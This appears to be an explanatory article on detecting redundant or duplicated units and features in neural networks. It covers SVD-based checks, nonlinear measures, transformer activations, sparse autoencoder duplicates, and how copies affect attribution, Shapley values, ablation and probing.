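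Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found curved structures for counting, weekdays and colors in language models, and take these structures as a sign of good representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the general claim that networks represent features as directions can't be tested, and that researchers should make the claim for one named feature at a time. They should also say whether they mean that a linear method can read the feature from the activations, or that later layers use it in that form. In the weekday example, a linear method can read the day from either pair of units, but later layers might use only one pair.

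### What nonlinear measures would find

Three kinds of nonlinear measure could detect some of these repeats. In the table, the intrinsic dimensions assume that the inputs vary continuously, and the mutual information is for the small examples above with every input equally likely:

| Repeat | SVD | Intrinsic dimension | SVD after adding squares and products | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
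| x and x² | 2 patterns | 1 | Finds the repeat | 1.52 bits, all the information in x² |
| Same rule on different inputs (a and b) | 2 patterns | 1 | Finds only that a and b are never on together | 1 bit out of 1.5 |
| Weekdays at two frequencies | 4 patterns | 1 | Finds the repeat | 2.81 bits, all the information about the day |

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small neighborhood of the activations. One common way to estimate it uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each input's activations to the nearest and second-nearest others. In d dimensions, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵈ, which gives the estimate

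d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

where the sum is over all N inputs. A gap between this number and the rank shows that the layer contains nonlinear relationships, but not which units they involve. Sheppard and colleagues cite findings that the intrinsic dimension of a trained layer can be orders of magnitude smaller than its width.

The main difficulty is getting enough data. Spacing points a tenth of the range apart takes about 10 inputs in one dimension and 10 billion in ten dimensions, so dimension estimates for high-dimensional layers tend to be too low. Noise in the activations raises the estimates.

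Kernel methods apply linear algebra to nonlinear functions of the activations. The simplest version adds the squares and products of units as new columns. The square of the x column then duplicates the existing x² column, which gives a zero singular value. This version also detects the repeated weekday feature, because cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ and sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ. But it detects cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 as well, which means only that the points lie on a circle.

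Adding the squares and pairwise products of 500 units' activations creates 125,250 more columns, so the check needs many more inputs. A kernel avoids writing out these columns by calculating the similarity between every pair of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, the similarity matrix has 100 million entries, and the time for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of inputs. The result also depends on the choice of kernel.

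Mutual information, the most general of these measures, is how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about another's. In the example, x and x² share 1.52 bits, which is all of the information in x² but only part of the 2.32 bits in x, so x determines x² but not the reverse. With continuous activations, the mutual information between x and x² is infinite, and any finite estimate depends on how finely you divide up the values. Every pair of units needs its own estimate, and like pairwise correlation, these estimates miss relationships that only appear among three or more units.

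None of these measures identifies the repeated rule in a and b. The one bit of information that a and b share is which half of the inputs is active. If b had activations (0, 0, 5, 3), it would apply a different rule, but the intrinsic dimension and the mutual information would be the same.

A more basic problem with allowing any nonlinear relationship is that if two units together identify the input, they determine every other unit in the layer, whatever those units compute. The tidy and messy skull networks both take only a pixel's position as input, so every layer in either network has an intrinsic dimension of at most 2. A useful nonlinear check therefore has to limit how complicated the relationships can be. The linear check sets a strict limit by allowing only linear ones.

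### Matching the inputs first

A linear check can still find a repeated rule if you know how the inputs correspond. In the example, a does to inputs 1 and 2 what b does to inputs 3 and 4, so swapping the two halves of b's column gives (1, 2, 0, 0), which is identical to a's column.

For the skull, the correspondence is a reflection. You could record every unit at each pixel and at the mirrored pixel, then look for units whose ordinary activations match a different unit's mirrored ones. Units that are already symmetric match themselves. This would take little compute and would test whether the trained networks learned the same rule for both sides. Kumar and colleagues have released the data for their three evolved networks, which would provide a comparison. For a language model, the matched inputs could be sentences that differ only in whether they mention pencils or chickens.

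This only works if you guess the correspondence in advance. Without a guess, you could sort each unit's activations by size and compare the sorted lists. That would match a and b, but it would also match any other units with similar distributions, including many unrelated ones.

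## How does the check work in language models and their learned dictionaries?

In the image networks above, every column of H was a unit, so it made sense to check whether one column copied another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which need a different version of the check because the columns of a transformer's central matrix aren't units. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study these models, need another version because their dictionaries are so large that linear dependencies are unavoidable.

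### Which matrix to decompose

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the residual stream is a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). No nonlinearity acts on these numbers separately, so you could rotate the whole list and keep the model's function the same by adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it, and slightly changing the normalization steps. The 768 coordinates are therefore fairly arbitrary axes, and it means little to say that one copies another.

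Rotating the axes can change comparisons between columns without changing the singular values. For example, two uncorrelated columns with lengths 10 and 1 have singular values 10 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have length about 7.1 and their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look like near-duplicates, although the singular values are still 10 and 1. In the residual stream, it is therefore best to avoid pairwise correlations, pivoted QR and scaling each column to length 1. The SVD can still show how many directions the model uses.

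The hidden layer of a fully connected block does have units, 3,072 of them in GPT-2 small. The rank limit described earlier applies to its pre-activations but not to its activations. The block then multiplies these activations by its outgoing weights. The resulting output has only 768 columns, so it can't be used to tell whether any of the 3,072 units are repeats.

| Matrix (one row per token) | What a tiny singular value suggests | Centring and scaling |
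|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations of a fully connected block | Some units may be redundant | Centre, then scale each unit to length 1 |
| Output of an attention layer or fully connected block | The layer hardly writes in this direction | Centre, and keep one scale for all columns |
| Residual stream | The model hardly uses this direction | Centre, deal with extreme values, and keep one scale for all columns |

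If the units are gated, the hidden activation to record is the product of the two parts, because the outgoing weights receive only the product.

### Extreme values can swamp the spectrum

If the average activation is a long vector μ, the uncentred matrix has a singular value of at least √N‖μ‖, which may be larger than all the others. Centring fixes this, but it doesn't remove massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first one. Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

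Suppose 768 coordinates are uncorrelated. All but one have a variance of 1, and the last is 1,000 on the first token of every 100-token text and 0 elsewhere. That coordinate has a variance of 9,900, or 93% of the total. It lowers the participation ratio from about 768 to 1.2, and only one direction now exceeds a threshold of 5% of the largest singular value, even though the other 767 coordinates haven't changed.

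Leaving out the first token sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the leading direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. A more reliable approach is to subtract the component along the leading direction and analyze the rest. The subtracted component still matters to the model, because massive activations affect which tokens the attention layers attend to.

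*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found the same contrast between models. In those with massive activations, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while other models needed hundreds. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, was among the models that needed hundreds. The results for the two Llama models might differ because only one of the samples included first tokens.

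### How many directions do language models use?

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough measurements in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They recorded 10 million activation vectors at each location, centred them and calculated Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. The table below gives results for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, as shares of the 4,096 dimensions. The last column shows how many directions are needed to recover 99% of the performance the model loses when zeros replace the activations.

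| Location | Effective rank | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| Fully connected output | about 90% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 100% | 96.9% |

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. They excluded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, which probably removed most of the massive activations. This may explain why their results differ from the 97% share for one direction in the same Llama model.

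The attention output is the exception. They trace its weakest directions mainly to the matrix that combines the heads' results, which shrinks some directions much more than others. They suggest this happens because different heads write into overlapping sets of directions. Some heads might be repeating each other's features or writing different features into the same directions, and the spectrum alone doesn't show which.

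In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with 70 million to 250 million parameters and varied the width of their fully connected blocks. Doubling the width multiplied the participation ratio of the hidden units by only about 1.3 to 1.5, although these fits were noisy. An entropy-based count, which is more sensitive to weak directions, grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. Neither count would have grown if the extra units had copied the existing ones evenly. The wider layers therefore seem to add mostly weak directions rather than copies, and as noted earlier, weak directions can still matter.

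A small sample can make a model's activations seem to use far fewer dimensions than they do. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the singular values of a Qwen model and a Llama model fall to nearly zero after 50 to 140 dimensions, and concludes that most of the activation space is inert. But the data came from only 200 prompts, with one row per prompt. The centred matrix therefore has a rank of at most 199, so at least 1,849 of the Qwen model's 2,048 dimensions would look empty regardless of the activations. The nearly full spectra from 10 million vectors are much better evidence of how many dimensions a model uses.

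### Reading weight matrices as words

You can also take the SVD of a language model's weights without running the model on any text. Unlike the SVD of activations, this measures how strongly a matrix stretches each direction, whether or not real activations ever point that way.

In 2022, two researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used this method to interpret GPT-2. They multiplied each singular vector of the attention heads and fully connected layers by the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens often shared a theme. One head, for example, had directions for fire, ice and dogs. The researchers used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions in each fully connected weight matrix of three GPT-2 models, and it found a theme in roughly 70% to 80% of them. The labels were noisy and probably too generous, but random matrices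 produced no such themes.

They also removed individual directions from the weights. Removing the fire direction made the model give "fire" a much lower probability in a sentence where that word was expected, while removing other directions had less effect. But editing one matrix rarely changed the model's overall behavior, and they suspected that many layers had similar functions.

Replies to their post gave several reasons for caution:

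- Singular vectors with close values can mix, as described earlier. The researchers answered that the values in their example were reasonably well spaced.
- An SVD of a simple table of word counts in documents also gives directions with recognizable themes. The themes could therefore come from patterns in language and not from anything special about the model's processing.
- If the model uses superposition, the SVD will miss some of its features.

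The spectra of weights and activity can also differ greatly. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compared the two in the attention heads of five language models. In the three models with 128 dimensions per head, it took 66 to 75 directions to account for 90% of the variance in the weights alone. It took only 10 or 11 for what the heads produced on real text, so the weights allow many more patterns than ordinary text produces.

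### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders try to find more features than the layer has dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a small language model in two steps. For an activation vector x, the encoder calculates how active each latent is:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The decoder then rebuilds x from these activations:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

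Each column of W_d is one latent's direction, with length 1. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the penalty λ encourages the autoencoder to use only a few latents for each input. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 units, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

The rank of W_d can't show whether a dictionary contains repeats. With 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions, W_d has rank at most 768 and therefore at least 23,808 independent null vectors, even if no two latents are alike. In the earlier example of superposition, the three directions at 120 degrees added up to zero, although they represented three different features.

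The SVD of the model's own activations can still help with training a dictionary. Wang and colleagues found that latents were more likely to be dead where the effective rank was low. When they initialized the latents along the layer's strongest directions and also changed the optimizer, the share of dead latents in a million-latent dictionary fell from 87% to less than 1%.

### Finding duplicate latents

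The usual test is the cosine similarity between two latents' directions. In 768 dimensions, random directions have cosines of around 0.04 in size, so a value of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Barez and colleagues suggest also checking how often the latents fire together, since duplicates tend to do so. Bussmann and Leask compared the two measures in autoencoders for GPT-2 and found that they agreed well (R² = 0.87). They included only pairs that scored above 0.5 on both, so the result doesn't show how often pairs score high on one measure but low on the other.

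Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, counted duplicates, meaning latents with highly similar directions, in several kinds of dictionary. These are the averages over three training runs for dictionaries of 12,288 latents, with about 64 active on each token:

| Type of dictionary | Duplicates in GPT-2 small | Duplicates in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 779 | 1,040 |
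| TopK | 103 | 50 |
| BatchTopK, which shares its limit across a batch | 100 | 42 |
| Matryoshka, whose first latents must also work alone | 1 | 1 |
| MP-SAE, which picks latents one at a time | 3,033 | 4,809 |
| ConSDL, the paper's own method | 0 | 0 |

The number of duplicates depends on the training method as well as the model. The ReLU penalty doesn't discourage exact copies. Replacing one latent that has an activation of 2 with two copies that each have an activation of 1 gives the same reconstruction and the same penalty. Under TopK, the second copy would use up one of the k latents allowed to be active.

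But this can't be the whole explanation. A place among the firing latents is more valuable when fewer can fire, yet in GPT-2, TopK dictionaries of this size had 205 duplicates when only 32 latents could fire and 34 when 128 could. Many of those duplicates may be latents that share a direction but fire on different inputs.

The duplicates also don't seem to be needed. ConSDL penalizes similar latents that fire together. At about 128 active latents per token, adding this penalty lowered the number of duplicates for Pythia-160M from 3,191 to 0 without reducing reconstruction quality.

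Some repeats have very different directions. Delisle and Tan found that TopK autoencoders often rebuild the single direction of the massive activations from dozens of latents, each pointing only partly along it. For example, latents with directions (0.4, 0.92) and (0.4, −0.92) can fire equally to produce (0.8, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) could produce the same vector, but the pair's cosine similarity is −0.68, so a search for similar directions would not flag them.

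These latents also change from one training run to the next. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the leading direction before training the autoencoder raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

Duplicate latents are therefore weak evidence that the model itself computes a feature twice. A lack of duplicates is also weak evidence that it doesn't, because if two units write the same feature in the same direction of the residual stream, an autoencoder may well represent their sum with one latent. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights often got scores similar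 to those for trained models, both for reconstruction and for how well a language model could explain their latents. So counting duplicates in a dictionary for a randomized model would be a useful baseline.

### Splitting and hedging

Two latents with similar directions may also result from feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Choi and colleagues give an example from an image model, where a ReLU autoencoder had one latent for beer bottles in general, while ConSDL had five related latents for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The five directions had pairwise cosines of about 0.5, and the latents fired on overlapping but different sets of images. Unlike true duplicates, they could not be merged without losing information.

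Bussmann and Leask studied how dictionaries change with size by training autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a latent in the larger dictionary novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7. Between 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, including one for "make sure". They then added each latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error:

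| Latent added | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing latent | 281 | 598 |

Adding a similar latent usually makes the autoencoder worse because it then counts the same feature twice. But about a third of the similar latents helped, so a cosine above 0.7 doesn't prove that a latent is redundant. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

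*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that dictionaries with too few latents have the opposite problem and mix correlated features together. In its simplest experiment, the data had two features at right angles and the autoencoder had one latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature appeared only with the first, in 20% of the cases where the first was active, the latent also included the second, about a quarter as strongly as the first.

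You can get nearly the same mixture from the SVD. If the first feature is active on 25% of inputs and both are active on 5%, the average products of the features are

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Feature 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

and the leading eigenvector of this matrix is proportional to (1, 0.24). The autoencoder mixes the features for much the same reason as the SVD does: getting both partly right gives a smaller squared error than getting one exactly right and ignoring the other. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the second feature never appears alone and including it doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the features tend to avoid each other, the latent includes a negative amount of the second one.

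To measure hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 new latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should change once a new latent takes over the feature that the old one partly represented. They therefore measured how much of the difference between the old latents in the two versions lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted how much lay along 64 random directions.

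In tests on Gemma-2-2b with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was by far the worst at 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero. The layer and the number of active latents mattered much less than dictionary size.

A larger dictionary solves only part of the problem, because it makes feature absorption worse. In absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific one fires instead. For example, a latent for American cities might fire on most of them but not on New York, which has its own latent. The number of latents for a concept therefore depends heavily on the size of the dictionary and doesn't show how many times the model computes that concept.

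### An SVD of the latents' activations

The rank limit of 768 applies to the latents' directions but not to their activations, because the encoder is nonlinear. You can therefore record how active each latent is on many inputs and treat the latents as the units in H. *Activation Pattern SVD* proposes a similar method, but to interpret latents rather than find duplicates. The singular vectors would provide a few typical activation patterns, and each latent's pattern would be a combination of them.

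The post presents this as a thought experiment, with no results. One commenter doubts that the matrix would have a low rank, since each latent is active on very few inputs. For example, if 1,000 latents each fired on a different set of inputs, the rank would be 1,000. Another concern in the replies is that the singular vectors would involve so many latents and inputs that they would be harder to interpret than the latents themselves.

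The post also conjectures that distances between latents in this decomposition would approximate the Jaccard distance, which is the number of inputs on which only one of two latents fires divided by the number on which at least one does. This fails without some rescaling. Two latents that each fire with strength 1 on ten inputs, none of them shared, are √20, or about 4.5, apart, and their Jaccard distance is 1. Two that each fire with strength 1 on 1,000 inputs, 950 of them shared, are 10 apart, although their Jaccard distance is only 0.10. Scaling each latent's column to length 1 puts the pairs in the right order, with distances of 1.41 for the first and 0.32 for the second.

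With that scaling, the method could be a reasonable test for true duplicates, because latents that always fire together in the same proportion would produce a singular value of zero. It would not detect most split latents, because latents that fire on separate inputs have orthogonal columns in H, however similar their directions are. For 24,576 latents, HᵀH takes about 4.8 gigabytes in 64-bit numbers, which is manageable.

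## How does the check compare with attribution, ablation and probing?

An SVD can show that two units repeat each other, but it doesn't show what they compute or whether the network uses them. Attribution, ablation and probing are the usual ways to find out, and repeated units distort each differently.

Take two units with identical activations, h₁ = h₂ = h, and suppose h is 1 on the input you are looking at. Here are four things the next step could do with them:

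| Next step | Gradients | Fall in output if you delete h₁, h₂, both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7h₁ + 0.3h₂ | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3, 1 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| 50h₁ − 49h₂ | 50, −49 | 50, −49, 1 | 50, −49 |
| max(h₁, h₂) | ambiguous | 0, 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

The output is 1 and the SVD of the activations is the same in every row, with one pattern in two units.

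### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the output would change for a small change in one unit's activation. Attribution methods often multiply the gradient by the activation to estimate the unit's contribution. If the output is γh₁ + (1 − γ)h₂ and both copies have activation h, their scores are γh and (1 − γ)h, so the scores reflect the arbitrary split between copies described earlier. If the output is the maximum of h₁ and h₂, there is no single correct gradient when the two are equal, and software either splits it between the units or assigns it all to one.

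Shilov and colleagues use the absolute value of this product to rank the units of Llama-3.1-8B. With weights of 50 and −49, both copies would rank very highly, though together they contribute only 1.

One remedy is to run the SVD check first and then add the signed scores of the copies, which gives h for every γ. For other linear dependencies, you can use the matrix L from the least-squares repair to combine the gradients for the kept and removed units, g_K and g_R, into g_K + L g_R. In the earlier example with 3A + B − 2C + 4D, this gives 9 for A and 2 for C. The choice of which units to keep is still partly arbitrary.

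Gradients can also find groups that an SVD of one layer would miss. Shilov and colleagues found the six "an" units, each in a different layer, by connecting units that repeatedly scored highly on the same prompts. They tested the scores on arithmetic units that other researchers had already identified in one layer, and the top 40 units included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. But units that carry out different steps of one computation also score highly together, so a group found this way needn't contain any repeats.

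Near-copies can be worse for attribution than exact copies. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual activations. Suppose two units have activations of 5 and 4.9, and the next step takes their maximum. On a path from zero, the first unit is larger all the way along, so it gets a score of 5 and the second gets 0. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a similar result for a minimum, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input.

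### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to units, you add the units one at a time in some order and record how much each one changes the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average of those changes over all possible orders. In the maximum example, whichever copy joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. With 5 and 4.9, the values are 2.55 and 2.45, which is a more sensible split than 5 and 0.

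The values always add up to the total change in output, but they don't show which units are redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows this with two identical models, each of which gets a value of ½ although either could replace the other. Ten copies would each get a tenth, so someone looking for important units might ignore all of them.

Copying a feature also reduces the credit given to other features. *What makes you unique?* (2021) calculates this effect for a Shapley value that measures how much each variable helps to identify someone in a dataset. If two variables carry one bit of information each and share half a bit, each gets a value of 0.75. If you add a copy of the first variable, the original and the copy get 0.42 each, or 0.83 together, and the second variable's value falls to 0.67 even though the variable itself hasn't changed.

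The result also depends on what "removing" a unit means. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare the two most common rules:

- Marginal Shapley values replace the missing activations with values from other inputs, ignoring the activations that are present.
- Conditional Shapley values use only replacements that are consistent with the activations that are present.

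When two units are copies, knowing one activation reveals the other. Conditional values therefore split the credit equally whatever γ is, which removes the arbitrary split. But they do this even when γ is 1 and the network ignores the second unit. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model that predicts mortality didn't use body mass index, but conditional values still rated it as important because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Marginal values would give it zero. Marginal values are therefore better for finding out what a network uses, even though they bring back the arbitrary split.

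Conditional values are also hard to estimate from recorded activations. The simplest method averages the outputs for all inputs that match the known activations exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no value occurs twice in the data, this method gives every feature the same credit. Continuous activations rarely repeat exactly, apart from zeros, so unrelated units could look like copies. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as equal, but the scores depended on which threshold they used.

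Correlation makes the ranking less reliable even when the features aren't exact copies. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) shows that with two features, there are always some cases in which the less influential one gets the larger Shapley value, and that these cases become more common as the correlation rises.

In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) propose taking a feature's smallest contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, instead of the average, which is its Shapley value. In their example, X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and only X₃ affects the outcome directly. The Shapley values are about 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. The minimums are 0, 0 and 1, because X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known.

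When two copies feed a maximum, both minimums are zero. That is correct for each copy alone, but deleting both would lose the feature. The method also assumes that if a feature adds nothing to some set of features, it adds nothing to any larger set. The last row of the table violates this assumption, because either copy adds 0 by itself and 1 when the other is already present. The minimum is therefore 0 even though both copies are necessary. Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying the method to parts of networks, including the latents of sparse autoencoders, but thresholds like the one in that row are common there.

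### Ablation

The table shows that deleting one copy can remove its share of the output, none of it, or all of it. When people talk about a backup, they usually mean the maximum case. In the ReLU example, both units are necessary even though they are exact copies, because neither can reach the threshold alone, and ablating them one at a time would give no sign that they are copies.

Deleting groups of units gives more information than deleting units one at a time. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six "an" units on 100 prompts, after switching off nearly all the other fully connected units in the same six layers. The average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference.

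However, the units did not contribute equally. The layer 14 unit alone kept the divergence down to 0.68, and adding the layer 5 unit lowered it to 0.07. But even the layer 14 unit was replaceable, since the divergence was about 0.2 with only the units in layers 5 and 12 present. By contrast, in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

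A group of 20 units has about a million subsets, and a layer of 500 units has far too many to test. The SVD check can help choose which groups in a layer are worth deleting together.

### The Geneformer experiments

A common summary of a joint ablation is the joint effect divided by the sum of the individual effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports this ratio for Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. The experiment deleted groups of sparse autoencoder latents rather than units, and the latents in each group were related to the same biological pathway, such as cell division.

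The companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), deletes a latent by setting it to zero and adding only the resulting change in the autoencoder's reconstruction to the model's activations. This keeps the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction errors out of the measured effect of the deletion.

| Latents deleted together | Groups tested | Joint effect ÷ sum of individual effects |
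|---|---|---|
| Pairs, same pathway | 20 | 0.74 |
| Triples, same pathway | 7 | 0.59 |
| Triple, two pathways | 1 | 0.56 |

Kendiukhov interprets the falling ratio as redundancy that increases with group size. This is plausible if deleting each latent disrupts much of the same later computation. But backup copies should push the ratio well above 1, as it is for the six units in Llama, because deleting one of two copies does little but deleting both does a lot. In Geneformer, only 7 of the 5,000 measured effects on later latents were larger than the sum of the effects of the individual deletions, so the experiment found almost no sign of backups.

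Ratios below 1 have at least two other explanations. One is that an earlier latent could provide the input for a later one, since the latents in each triple came from layers 0, 5 and 11. If each step in such a chain is necessary, deleting any step has the full effect, so the ratio is ½ for two steps and ⅓ for three, even if the steps all compute different things.

The effect size may also matter. Kendiukhov uses Cohen's d, which divides an average change by a standard deviation. Suppose this is the standard deviation of the change from cell to cell, and two latents have independent effects of equal size. Deleting both doubles the average change but multiplies its standard deviation by √2, so the ratio is

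2 / (2√2) ≈ 0.71

The ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for two independent effects and 1/√3, or about 0.58, for three. These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. If the standard deviation didn't grow in this way, independent effects would give a ratio of 1, and the reported values would show real overlap.

The cross-pathway triple is another reason for caution. If shared pathways caused the overlap, this triple's ratio would probably be higher, although one triple isn't enough to tell. The study is good evidence that effects in Geneformer aren't simply additive on this scale, but weak evidence that the model computes the same feature more than once.

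### Probing

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. For example, a probe might predict whether a sentence is positive or negative. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. Probes can therefore help interpret a pattern that the SVD finds, but they need labeled examples of a property that someone has thought of in advance.

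How a probe treats copies depends on its penalty on large weights. Suppose a linear probe has to predict h from the two copies. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. A ridge penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂²), favors equal weights, and the solution is

w₁ = w₂ = S / (2S + λ)

where S is the sum of h² over the inputs. One unit alone would get a weight of S/(S + λ), so with a small penalty, adding a copy roughly halves the weight.

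By contrast, a lasso penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), is the same for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as for weights of 1 and 0. Breheny's *High dimensional data analysis* gives an example with two identical columns in which every pair of non-negative weights with the same total is equally good. The usual algorithm updates one weight at a time, so if it starts from zero, the first column it updates gets all the weight. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* warns that the lasso makes a similarly arbitrary choice between predictors that are highly correlated but not identical.

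The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced it partly to keep or drop strongly correlated predictors together. *ElasticNet* (Zou) gives a limit on the difference between two columns' weights, which holds for columns of equal length and suitable error measures. The limit is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the columns, so raising the correlation from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes it ten times smaller.

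Ridge divides the weight evenly only if the copies have the same scale. If h₂ is 2h₁, the second unit gets twice the weight and contributes four times as much to the prediction. It is best to standardize the units first, as with the SVD.

### Readable does not mean used

Suppose γ is 1, so the network does not use h₂. A ridge probe still puts half of its weight on h₂, because fitting the probe does not involve the outgoing weights.

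A probe may even succeed when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares trained language models with 100 versions that have random weights. In one test, a linear probe for spatial information explained about 45% of the variance using the model's initial word embeddings. It still explained 38% after these embeddings passed through transformer layers with random weights. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a random network as well as with guessing.

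Researchers often test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and measuring the loss of performance. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why copies make this test unreliable. If two coordinates both contain y and the probe uses only the first, deleting the first leaves y intact in the second. The original probe then fails, but a newly trained one works perfectly. The network's performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which coordinate the network uses.

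When two units are exact copies, the probe's penalty determines whether deleting the probe's direction removes both. A lasso probe may use only the first unit, as in Jiang's example, in which case deleting its direction leaves the second copy. A ridge probe has the direction (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that removes both copies.

Jiang tested small sequence models on three tasks, including tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang then used a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, which deletes a direction, trains a new probe, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance or the process reaches a limit.

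On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy. But deleting all the directions found by the repeated method removed 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%.

Bringing a probe down to chance usually required deleting more than half of a layer's 128 directions. This doesn't mean the layer had dozens of copies of a feature, because a probe can use faint traces of the same information once the strongest directions are gone. A linear probe can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. In one run, deleting 23 directions left the probe at chance, but the model still solved the task.

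### Do random groups of units contain everything?

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, used probes to test how widely a layer spreads information across its units. They trained linear probes for other image datasets on randomly chosen units from the last hidden layer of ImageNet-trained networks. In ResNet50, a probe on a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

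They also measured how many units they could discard at random while keeping at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The same layer of ResNet50 looks highly redundant for CIFAR-10 and much less so for the 102 kinds of flower, so apparent redundancy depends on what the probe has to predict as well as on the network. Results varied little between random picks of units, so the information wasn't concentrated in a few of them.

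Nanda and colleagues found that once a group contained more than about 20% of the units, it performed about as well as the same number of principal components. This result, like the clones that Doimo and colleagues found, could arise from units that are different mixtures of a few strong directions, with no two units alike. Consistent with this, training the network with dropout or with a penalty on correlated units made almost no difference to the redundancy. If near-duplicate units had caused the redundancy, the penalty should have reduced it.

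Random projections, which mix all the units into a smaller number of random sums, did clearly worse than the same number of randomly chosen units. This result fits less well with the idea that every unit is just a random mixture of the same few directions, because we would then expect both to perform about equally.

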